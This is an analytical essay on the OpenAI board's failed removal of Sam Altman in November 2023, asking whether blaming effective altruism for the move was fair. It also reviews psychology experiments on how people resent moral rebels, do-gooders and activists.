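# How failed safety interventions come to be judged as ideological overreach

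## The OpenAI board's failed removal of its chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were losing their seats. The board's power to dismiss him was never much in doubt. Altman had acknowledged it in an interview with Bloomberg earlier that year, in a remark reprinted by Analytics India Magazine: "The board can fire me; I think that's important." Fortune (2024) quoted a shorter acknowledgment from Davos, two months after the firing: "The board did that."

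Before the board lost, some commentators attributed the firing to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement to which two of the directors had ties. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, collected examples of this view on the Monday after the firing. Others saw the events as rich investors defeating a nonprofit, as Scientific American's opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* does.

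In other fields too, when someone tries to slow or check a powerful organization on safety grounds and loses, critics attribute the attempt to a movement's beliefs and leave aside the evidence behind it. That explanation may be correct, but it may also be convenient for the organization that won, or distract from more ordinary causes, such as a badly run process and too little power. OpenAI is a good first case because several of the people involved testified under oath in 2026, in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left.

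A *safety intervention* is an attempt by a board, regulator, employee or scientist to stop, slow or check an organization because of a feared harm. *Ideological overreach* is the charge that such an attempt went beyond the evidence, or beyond the mandate of the people making it, because of a belief system they already held. *Attribution to a movement* means explaining what people did by their ties to a group instead of by the reasons they gave. The charge and the attribution usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. A director with no affiliations could overreach out of private conviction. A critic could also be right that a director had worked in a movement's institutions without having shown anything about why she voted as she did.

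It is not settled whether the firing was a safety intervention. The board cited Altman's lack of candour, and two senior executives denied within days that safety was the reason. The case for counting it as one is that the board's job was to hold the company to a mission about safe AI, and the board complained that Altman's conduct stopped it from doing that job.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

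OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, which donors were not going to supply, so they created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Under the terms in OpenAI (2019), investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. The limit for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment.

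The nonprofit's board controlled the company. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, the founding statement of its mission, came before their own financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

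The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. From that point on, the licences held by Microsoft, the largest investor, would not cover the new technology (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Microsoft accepted these terms and committed $13 billion over three deals, $10 billion of it in 2023, without a seat on the board.

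The directors could formally overrule anyone, but their position was weaker in practice. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, an analysis from the Monday after the firing, points out that OpenAI needed more money to keep hiring and to train larger models, and that this gave Microsoft leverage that wasn't written into any contract.

Choosing and dismissing the chief executive is ordinary work for a nonprofit board. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's case that a board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Schizer, whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, agreed with Altman on this point.

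The 2023 arrangement no longer exists. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced a restructuring that left the nonprofit in control and gave it ordinary equity in the business. The cap on Microsoft's returns ended at the same time.

### The six directors and effective altruism

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. None of the independent directors held equity in OpenAI.

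OpenAI's board had nine voting members in 2022, according to its tax filing for that year, but three left between March and July 2023: the investor Reid Hoffman, over possible conflicts with his investments; Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president. OpenAI had not replaced them by November, so the four members who voted to remove the chief executive were a majority.

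Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement that seeks to do the most good with the resources available. Much of it concerns how to give money away intelligently. Part of the movement treats a catastrophe caused by AI as a leading concern, often because of longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people now. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter essay from the same Monday, notes that EA groups like to fund what others neglect and were paying for research on AI's long-run consequences well before most people had used a language model.

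The reputation of effective altruism (EA) had suffered badly a year before the OpenAI affair. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known adherents, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was getting rich to give the money away. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it emerged that he had defrauded its customers of billions of dollars. He was awaiting sentence when the OpenAI board acted. Roberts opened his column by noting that both episodes involved a start-up founder named Sam and happened in November, but he conceded that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed to the trouble at OpenAI.

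Two of the four directors who voted for removal had documented ties to the movement. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose giving follows EA principles. Her employer in 2023, CSET, had started with a $55 million grant from the foundation. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that incubates EA nonprofits and received more than $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Both women also advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Roberts could not establish whether Sutskever belonged to the movement. Fan and Nguyen list a different possible conflict for D'Angelo, who was developing a chatbot platform called Poe. They regard Poe as a competitor to OpenAI, though he has described it as more of a collaborator.

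These are facts about jobs, board seats and grants. Fan and Nguyen go further, calling Toner and McCauley adherents of EA and suggesting that this belief may have influenced their decisions. They support this partly with a description of the Centre for the Governance of AI as "highly ideological", which they source to a blog post from 18 November 2023, the day after the firing. This is weak evidence for a claim about how two people voted. Toner and McCauley also had only two of the board's six votes, so they could not have removed anyone on their own.

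The movement also had long-standing ties to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit $30 million in 2017, while Altman was a director, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. He stepped down in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a rival AI company. Toner joined that September.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that after a "deliberative review process" it had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair and his board seat and was supposed to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. In *A statement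 from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) said he was committed to the partnership and "to Mira and the team".

On Saturday 18 November, OpenAI's leaders gave staff conflicting explanations for the removal. Sutskever told a company meeting that it had been necessary to ensure that OpenAI built AGI for the benefit of all humanity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and blamed "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". According to press reports that day, the board, under pressure from investors and staff, already wanted Altman back.

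On Sunday 19 November, Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters, but that night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, instead of reinstating Altman. Shear then posted that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to lead a new research team, which gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go if they left.

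On Monday 20 November, the employees published a letter to the board. In the text that Fortune (2023) quoted, the signers worded their threat to resign carefully, writing that they "may choose" to leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them that it had positions for every OpenAI employee. They demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign, and asked for two new lead independent directors, naming Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. They accused the board of lacking the competence to oversee the company and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

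Counts of the signatures vary, mostly, it seems, because the list kept growing:

| Source | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) | about 500 |
| Fan and Nguyen | nearly 670 of 700 |
| The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) | 747 of 770, by the end of Monday |

The last figure is 97 percent of the staff. The signers included Murati, whom the board had promoted on Friday, and Sutskever, who had voted for the firing.

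Sutskever also apologized in public, writing, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." People familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that employees had been pressing him all weekend to change sides. In court in May 2026, he said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called the reversal "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). These statements express regret about the consequences of the board's actions but don't withdraw the complaints about Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports his testimony that he had been considering those complaints for about a year.

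The other three directors held out through Monday, willing to test whether the staff would really leave. Meanwhile, venture investors were looking into legal action, and one of them, Vinod Khosla, called on Shear to quit. Rival companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Nadella said he would back Altman whether Altman ended up at OpenAI or at Microsoft, so Microsoft had much less to lose from a delay than the board did.

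Late in the evening of Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return, with a new initial board of Taylor as chair, the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* reproduced the announcement. Fan and Nguyen date the return to Wednesday 22 November. The old board, including Sutskever, had voted for his return.

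Altman and Taylor gave the details in messages to staff on 29 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were off the board. Altman and Brockman had their executive jobs back but not their board seats, Murati returned to her old post, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The new board also promised an independent review of the events and later hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

### Three meanings of "failure"

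Someone who calls this episode a failure may mean that opponents reversed the decision, that the decision did harm, or that the fear behind it was wrong. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The reversal was clear but not total. Altman returned without a board seat and reported to a board that included one of the directors who had fired him. A review of the affair was still to come.

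The harm from the firing is harder to judge. On the Monday, Roberts thought that investors stood to lose billions. Nine days later, Altman told his staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. In October 2025, Taylor valued the nonprofit's stake alone at about $130 billion, and during the 2026 trial it was estimated at $200 billion. Those numbers show little sign of lasting commercial damage, but they don't prove that the firing was harmless, because the company avoided the threatened mass resignation only after the board gave way.

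The episode may also have harmed oversight itself. Fan and Nguyen argue that it weakened control over safety at OpenAI by showing that business pressure could override the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there at the time, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. If they are right, the old directors damaged the oversight they were there to protect. But most of that damage came from their defeat, and it is weak evidence of whether they had good reason to act.

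Whether the directors' fear was wrong depends on what they feared. Documents and witnesses can show whether their chief executive was misleading them, but nothing that happened between the Friday and the Wednesday showed whether OpenAI was building dangerous systems too quickly. The 747 signatures showed whom the staff wanted to work for. Some of the signers knew Altman well, so their support may be some evidence of his honesty, but they also had a share in OpenAI's profits to protect and jobs waiting at Microsoft.

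## The case that ideology drove the interventions too far

Many of the people who thought the OpenAI directors were wrong also thought they knew why. On their account, the directors held a belief about AI that an ordinary company board would not hold, and it carried them further than their evidence or their position could justify. The argument has four steps:

1. The people who intervened believed that AI could do extreme harm, up to human extinction.
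2. Someone who believes this can justify almost any cost in the present.
3. Ordinary evidence does little to weaken the belief.
4. So a small, unelected group used its formal power in a way that staff, investors and the public had never accepted.

The fullest statement came from Stuttaford (2023), in *AI*, a column for the conservative magazine National Review.

### The argument in its holders' terms

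Stuttaford saw the belief in the board's announcement. Its closing paragraph mentioned OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity and the company's "dramatic growth", which he took as a hint that the growth was what the board really objected to. He also cited a report in The Atlantic that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that does not meet a human's objectives, and set fire to it at a leadership retreat. Stuttaford thought this looked like superstitious dread.

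If a board believes it can reduce the risk of human extinction, even a tiny reduction can seem to justify a huge financial loss. Suppose it thinks that removing a chief executive will lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in a remark quoted by Roberts that the firing might have destroyed $80 billion in value. That comes to $10 million a life, close to the figure US agencies use to value a prevented death, so a one-in-a-million effect would be roughly enough to justify wrecking the company. If the board also counts future people, as longtermists do, a far smaller effect would be enough. Nobody has shown that an OpenAI director made such a calculation. Critics worry that anyone who accepts the premises can always make one, and that it will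 nearly always favour acting.

Some writers had made the same complaint about effective altruism before the firing. Malik (2023) discussed the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that some guards at Auschwitz may not have acted wrongly if crueller men would otherwise have taken their places. Malik thought this logic could "justify almost any action", including Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX, though he supposed most of the movement's supporters would reject such arguments. The music critic Ted Gioia warned in *Why I Ran Away from Philosophy Because of Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in The Honest Broker, that the movement's philosophy could do damage on the largest scale.

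Critics also cited examples of how far a believer might go. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, called for global limits on AI development that governments could enforce by bombing rogue data centres. For a corporate example, Stuttaford cited Helen Toner's reported remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission.

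Critics claim that the belief resists evidence, partly because a product that causes no disaster this year doesn't refute a prediction of disaster in ten years. Orlowski (2023), in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, added a social explanation, comparing the movement to QAnon, the conspiracy movement whose followers await mass arrests of politicians. He argued that believers in both groups gain status by making confident predictions and expect a future event to prove them right. Stuttaford thought that people learn what can go wrong with AI, and how to fix it, by developing and selling it. If he is right, a board that slows the work also loses evidence that might have changed its mind.

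Another question is who had agreed to let such a board decide. OpenAI's investors had signed terms that put the mission ahead of their returns, but at least one attached little importance to the structure. Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested in 2019, told a conference in the week of the firing that people "get hung up on structure" and asked "who freaking cares?" if the aim was to change the world. The independent directors held no equity, so they would not share the investors' losses. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. To Stuttaford, this did not look like the behaviour of people who expected AI to end the world.

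The public had not elected the directors. Stuttaford accepted that shareholders, courts and regulators should hold AI companies to account, but he objected to supervision by "a self-appointed priesthood". He wanted elected representatives to make the decisions that affect humanity as a whole.

Some holders of this view saw a pattern well beyond OpenAI. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a newsletter essay written as the events unfolded, groups AI safety with climate policy and pandemic preparedness. It argues that in each field a feared disaster supports an industry of think tanks, philanthropies and boards whose precautions do more harm than good. Its main examples are the Covid lockdowns and school closures. Orlowski thought effective altruists had also hijacked the British government's AI safety summit.

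### A weaker charge and a stronger one

People who blamed effective altruism for Altman's firing made one or both of two claims. The weaker claim is that the movement supplied OpenAI with inexperienced, insular directors who handled a hard job badly, in which case experienced directors with the same beliefs might have managed the affair well or avoided it. The stronger claim is that the movement's doctrine itself required the firing, in which case experienced believers would have fired Altman too, and might have kept him out.

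The news start-up Semafor made the weaker claim that effective altruism had a "strange detachment from practical expertise" and that its followers were "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* quotes the passage.

Others made much the same complaint about competence without mentioning effective altruism. For *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, published in Fortune, MacLellan (2023) asked governance specialists about the firing. They criticized the board for being small and inexperienced, not involving its own chair and surprising its investors. One of them, Jo-Ellen Pozner of Santa Clara University, thought the board might have made the right decision but undermined it by carrying it out poorly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was still making the complaint in May 2026, when he told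 a court that the board's handling of the firing was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. So the weaker charge needs some evidence that effective altruism added something to ordinary inexperience. Obsolete doubted that it had, since two of the four directors who voted for removal, Adam D'Angelo and Sutskever, held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded.

The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* makes the stronger charge most plainly. ("Doomer" is a hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe.) The piece argues largely by elimination. An OpenAI executive had ruled out malfeasance, so the board's complaint about candour looked like a pretext, which left the directors' shared fear of superintelligent AI as the motive. It concludes that the firing "was not about misconduct;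 it was about ideology", and that a tiny group of doomsayers had hijacked the company. But a chief executive can mislead a board without doing anything a company would call malfeasance, so ruling out malfeasance doesn't show that the complaint was a pretext.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, traced the OpenAI board's concerns about AI safety to effective altruism's "outsized influence" in Silicon Valley. Its *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, a summary of an article for Forbes, says that safety "likely" divided the board from Altman. It also complains that the movement's leaders were prone to ethical lapses, which is a reason to distrust them but not evidence about the board's decision.

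Khosla made both charges in an op-ed for The Information. The weaker one was that fancy titles, such as Toner's, which he quoted, can give people a false sense that they understand how entrepreneurs innovate. He also wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have set back free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. The word "misapplication" leaves open the possibility that a believer who applied effective altruism more wisely would have kept Altman. Three weeks after Altman's return, Khosla dropped that qualification. Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk of sentient*, reported him as saying that misinformed directors had been "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". Khosla put the risk of sentient AI killing humanity at about the same level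 as that of an asteroid strike.

Khosla and Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, both had money in the company, and they spoke at the same conference on the same day. Hoffman called the firing "a failure of board governance" and, in Robison's account, did not mention religion.

Altman reportedly held a version of the stronger view. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that Infonomena quotes, reported that he thought control of the board had passed to people who worried too much about safety and were influenced by the movement. He had also called the movement "incredibly flawed", according to Stuttaford.

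Other critics were more careful. In his outburst about $80 billion, Armstrong described what the board had done if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down). Infonomena called the board "potentially ideologically motivated". Later critics tended to drop these qualifications. In 2024 The New Atlantis listed the firing among the movement's controversies, qualified only by "reportedly".

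### Errors about the directors' ties

Much of the early coverage overstated how many directors belonged to the effective altruism movement. Semafor wrote that three of the six, Toner, Tasha McCauley and D'Angelo, had "deep ties" to it. Obsolete agreed about Toner and McCauley, and examined the evidence about D'Angelo. He had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire who funds Open Philanthropy, and he sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Semafor also wrote that he had echoed the movement's concerns about AI, but gave no link to support this. None of the long-time effective altruists whom Obsolete asked thought he was one of them. Mentions on the movement's main online forum are a crude measure, but they also suggest that he lacked deep ties. Toner's name appeared there 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's never.

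Semafor also described Sutskever's views on AI as generally sympathetic to effective altruism. Obsolete replied that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had worried about superintelligent machines too, and asked whether that made them sympathizers.

Other accounts were less careful. The Daily Beast claimed that all the remaining directors had links to the movement, but it gave none for D'Angelo, and it relied partly on remarks by Emmett Shear, who arrived only after the vote. Stuttaford wrote that three directors were closely involved but named only two. Orlowski described the whole board as effective altruism enthusiasts and wrote that OpenAI "was founded on the principles of EA". *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023), makes almost the same claim about the founding in its abstract. But Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI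 came more than a year after the founding, and the founders included Altman and Elon Musk. Orlowski also wrote that Gioia left Oxford to escape the movement, but Gioia's own essay describes teachers who taught him similar ideas long before the movement existed.

OpenAI made the opposite mistake shortly before the firing, when a spokesman told the technology site VentureBeat that "none of our board members are effective altruists". The Daily Beast and Obsolete both rejected this claim, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Platformer and Roberts got the count right while the crisis was still going on, identifying Toner and McCauley as the directors with ties to effective altruism.

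By the corrected count, only two of the four directors who voted for removal, Toner and McCauley, belonged to the movement. A claim that its doctrine explains the whole result would also have to account for the votes of D'Angelo and Sutskever. The doctrine could still have decided the outcome, because there would have been no majority if either Toner or McCauley had voted the other way.

### What would have to be true

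The stronger charge holds only if people without the belief, given the same evidence, would have decided differently.

D'Angelo's vote is the closest thing to a test of the stronger charge. He had the board's evidence and no documented commitment to the movement, and he voted for removal. This counts against the charge, but it is only one vote, and he may have had reasons of his own.

Sutskever is harder to place. He was not clearly a member of the movement, but he did fear what advanced AI might do. The charge becomes more plausible if it is about that fear instead of membership. But Altman had also publicly warned of catastrophic risks from AI, so the fear alone cannot explain why some of the people who shared it fired another. The charge would have to be about how strongly the directors held that fear, or how much they were willing to sacrifice because of it, and job histories and grant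 records show neither.

Khosla, Hoffman and most of the staff opposed the board. Their opposition is poor evidence of what a board without the belief would have done, because they hadn't seen what the directors had seen. IBTimes UK's *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure Why The Board Fired* reported that weeks after the firing, Hoffman still did not know the reason for it.

The directors' own explanation, given under oath in 2026, would make sense to a board with no views on extinction. Newsday reported Toner's testimony that the process began when Sutskever brought her his concerns, and that the reasons were doubts about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She has an obvious interest in that account. Even if it is accurate, her beliefs may have affected how much the dishonesty mattered to her. A director who thinks the product could kill everyone will tolerate less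 evasion from the person building it than a director who thinks it is a useful chatbot. This is probably the most defensible form of the view, because it does not assume that anyone lied about their reasons.

The claim is also very hard to test at OpenAI, because the company had written the same concern into the directors' job. A director who had no private fear of AI but took the mission seriously would also have had grounds to be strict about candour. Stuttaford wanted OpenAI to drop that part of its charter and pursue returns for its shareholders. But if the mission called for that strictness, the directors stayed within their mandate, and his complaint is with the people who designed the company that way, including Altman.

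## The case that the charge of ideology protects the organization being checked

The OpenAI board complained that Sam Altman had misled the directors, a factual claim that their opinions about human extinction could not settle. Yet within three days of his firing, much of the public argument was about effective altruism. Some of the directors' defenders think a charge of ideology generally moves attention from the organization's conduct to the critic's character, so that nobody examines the original complaint. The charge helps the organization even when the people making it sincerely believe it.

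The charge is also much easier to make than to answer. A director can use documents to show that a chief executive lied to her, but no document could show that her beliefs had no influence on her vote. If she tries to rebut the charge, the discussion stays on her rather than on the chief executive's conduct.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this case about OpenAI at length in *OpenAI #12*. He is worried about AI himself, and he thinks Altman's conduct merited dismissal. He calls the safety and effective altruism story "a false narrative largely spread by Altman's allies", helped by people who dislike anyone worried about AI. In his account, the safety dispute mattered only because it gave Altman a motive for trying to remove directors.

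Mowshowitz relies heavily on an investigation by Keach Hagey, which The Wall Street Journal published in early 2025. Hagey reported that Altman told Ilya Sutskever that Tasha McCauley wanted Helen Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, though McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz thinks this lie alone required the board to fire Altman, and directors of a company that has nothing to do with AI might well agree. But he goes too far in claiming that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members are lying about what happened, because directors can describe events honestly and still misjudge how serious they are.

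Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, recalls an earlier case in which people with ties to effective altruism tried to remove a boss for dishonesty. In April 2018, early employees of Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, tried to force him out over his lying and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power, so they resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was a trustee, but he stayed on its board until 2019. Their complaint was an ordinary one, and it turned out to be right.

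### How Altman's side won the argument

The directors said almost nothing while people were making up their minds. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to their wish to protect Mira Murati, who had supplied much of their information. They were counting on her support, but when they asked her to replace Altman, they didn't even tell her why they had fired him, and she then turned against them.

The directors' complaint was also hard to explain in a press release. Toner later said, in remarks that Gizmodo quoted, that Altman could always find "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" for any single incident, and that the four directors stopped believing him after years of this. A board needs many examples to show such a pattern, and these directors would have had to take theirs from colleagues' private messages.

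Lawyers and contracts also discouraged people from talking. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*, reported Toner's claim that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI aggressively used non-disclosure agreements that people could not mention, and threatened to confiscate their equity. Employees who might have backed up the independent directors had equity to lose, though the directors themselves did not. Even while defending the directors that week, Lovely had to write that "we still don't really know why" they had acted.

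Altman's supporters were free to talk, and many of them had money at stake. Lovely notes that the firing derailed a planned sale of employees' shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. The effective altruism explanation was already in print by the Monday, before anyone had won, but Altman's victory probably helped it last, partly through outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out.

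It is hard to blame Altman's allies for the story that safety activists were behind his firing. Brad Lightcap did not encourage that story when he told staff that safety practices were not the reason for the firing. But he also ruled out malfeasance, and The Daily Beast relied on that to argue by elimination. Nobody at OpenAI had to promote the story, because it was enough to clear Altman of wrongdoing while the directors stayed silent.

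Effective altruism was a ready explanation because it had a name, a recent scandal and two members on OpenAI's board. Hagey's article opens with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel told Altman that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI and that "the safety people" would destroy it. Mowshowitz feared that many readers would stop there and accept Thiel's version, which the rest of the article contradicts.

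Other people blamed incompetence. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, quotes Swisher, a technology journalist, as writing that "a clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery". Mowshowitz considers this charge a distraction too, though he agrees that the board botched the firing. A board accused of incompetence may still be right about its chief executive, but a charge of ideology gives people a reason to disbelieve what the board tells them.

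Toner gave her fullest public account in May 2024, six months after the firing, in what she called her first long interview since the investigation into it had closed. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and was "in some cases outright lying to the board". The payments news site PYMNTS listed three of her examples:

- The board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.
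- Altman did not disclose his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund.
- He gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on multiple occasions.

The LessWrong forum post *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* went through her claims one at a time, which hardly anyone could have done in November 2023. Hagey's article came out the year after the post, and the sworn testimony came in 2026. It is unknown how many people changed their minds, but Altman had long been back in charge by then.

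### Experiments on rebels, do-gooders and activists

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four experiments on whether people reject someone who takes a moral stand. In three of them, participants played detective and chose a burglar from three suspects, with the evidence pointing to the only black one. They then read a form supposedly from another participant, who had either made the same choice or refused, calling the task offensive. Participants who had done the task themselves liked the person who refused less than the person who complied. People who had only watched did not share this dislike. In the other experiment, which used a speech against the participants' own views, observers preferred the rebel.

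The table shows the gap in liking among people who had gone along with the task, using figures from Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*. The last row is a replication from a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies, and its gap is a rough calculation from the published test.

| Experiment | Sample | Preference for the obedient person, in standard deviations | p-value |
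|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Speech against one's own view | 60 | 1.19 | .02 |
| 2. Burglary task | 49 | 0.71 | .10 |
| 3. Burglary task, men only | 117 | 0.61 | .02 |
| 4. Burglary task | 48 in this comparison | 0.96 | .001 |
| Replication of experiment 4 | 48 in this comparison | about 0.5 | .097 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and psychologists usually want it below .05. According to Replication Index, several of the original p-values are so close to .05 that questionable research practices are likely.

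The replication also tested whether people stop resenting rebels once they feel good about themselves. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) describes three groups, in which 20 people judged someone obedient, 28 judged a rebel, and 27 judged a rebel after writing about a personal quality they were proud of. The overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = .147), so the project counted the replication as a failure. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* objects that the writing task had changed. The original participants wrote for eight minutes in a laboratory and produced a median of 112 words, compared with 29 words online. This could explain why the writing had little effect, but it can't explain why the gap between the first two groups was smaller than in the original study, since neither group did the writing. The resentment is probably real but smaller than the 2008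 results suggested.

In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2011), Minson and Monin studied attitudes toward a real group, vegetarians. They asked 47 meat-eating students for three words about vegetarians, and 47 percent gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more strongly students expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative their words were (a correlation of −.52). In a second experiment, with 255 students, half thought about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians, and half rated them first. Thinking about the judgment first raised the average score for negative views from 3.62 to 3.79 on a seven-point scale, a small effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

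A follow-up survey of 67 people found that vegetarians judged meat-eaters less harshly than meat-eaters thought they did. Another result is some evidence against the view that attacking a critic protects what the critic is criticizing. Students who had first been given a chance to disparage vegetarians were slightly less supportive of eating meat afterwards, though the difference was only marginally significant. Minson and Monin, who had not predicted this, suggest that after disparaging vegetarians, people felt less need to attack their message.

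Later work suggests that people resent do-gooders under narrower conditions than earlier work had implied. *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* reports that people resented those who made sustainable choices for moral reasons only when the example threatened their moral self-image. Observers who faced no such threat preferred them to people who acted from self-interest. *Do-gooder derogation in children* describes a similar pattern by middle childhood. Children liked a generous character less when another child's giving had outdone their own, though they still preferred the generous one. Even people who have acted against their own values do not always resent someone who refuses to do the same. Dutch students who supported gay rights, but had agreed to write an essay against them, still thought well of someone who refused.

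Other research looks at what happens to the critic's message. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), Nadia Bashir and colleagues tested whether a stereotype of activists makes people less willing to follow them. In their pilot studies, described by Sightline Institute (2013), Americans associated environmentalists with words like "tree-hugger" and "hippie". Jarrett describes the main experiments in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (2014). Students read about a feminist who either attended rallies or held social fundraising events, then read an article supposedly by her about the obstacles women face. Those who read about the "typical" feminist, who attended rallies, saw her as more militant and eccentric and reported fewer intentions to support women's rights. A study about an environmentalist, with 140 Americans recruited online, gave much the same result.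 Jarrett gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Stereotypes of activists can also be positive, as the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) points out, so a label need not always hurt.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

None of these experiments involved a board, and in most of them people judged a stranger with no power over them. The closest test is by Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?*, who varied how much formal authority the objector had. In their first experiment, employees recalled a colleague who had or had not acted against unethical behaviour at work. The second used a biased hiring task, and in the third a member of an online team refused to finish a business case because of child labour. Participants rated the person's warmth from 1 to 7:

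| Experiment | Junior, objected | Junior, complied | Senior, objected | Senior, complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled incidents, 239 employees | 4.10 | 4.63 | 4.43 | 4.00 |
| Hiring task, 186 employees | 3.16 | 5.06 | 3.62 | 4.75 |
| Team task, 134 students | 3.82 | 5.56 | 4.70 | 5.61 |

Objecting hurt senior people less than junior people in every experiment, and in the recalled incidents it made senior people seem warmer. The evidence that juniors were penalized in those incidents is weak, because the effect is significant only after adjusting for how well the two colleagues had got on before. In the hiring task, participants were also more inclined to snub or pressure juniors who objected than juniors who complied, but this was not true for seniors. Wellman and colleagues think people expect those in authority to take a stand.

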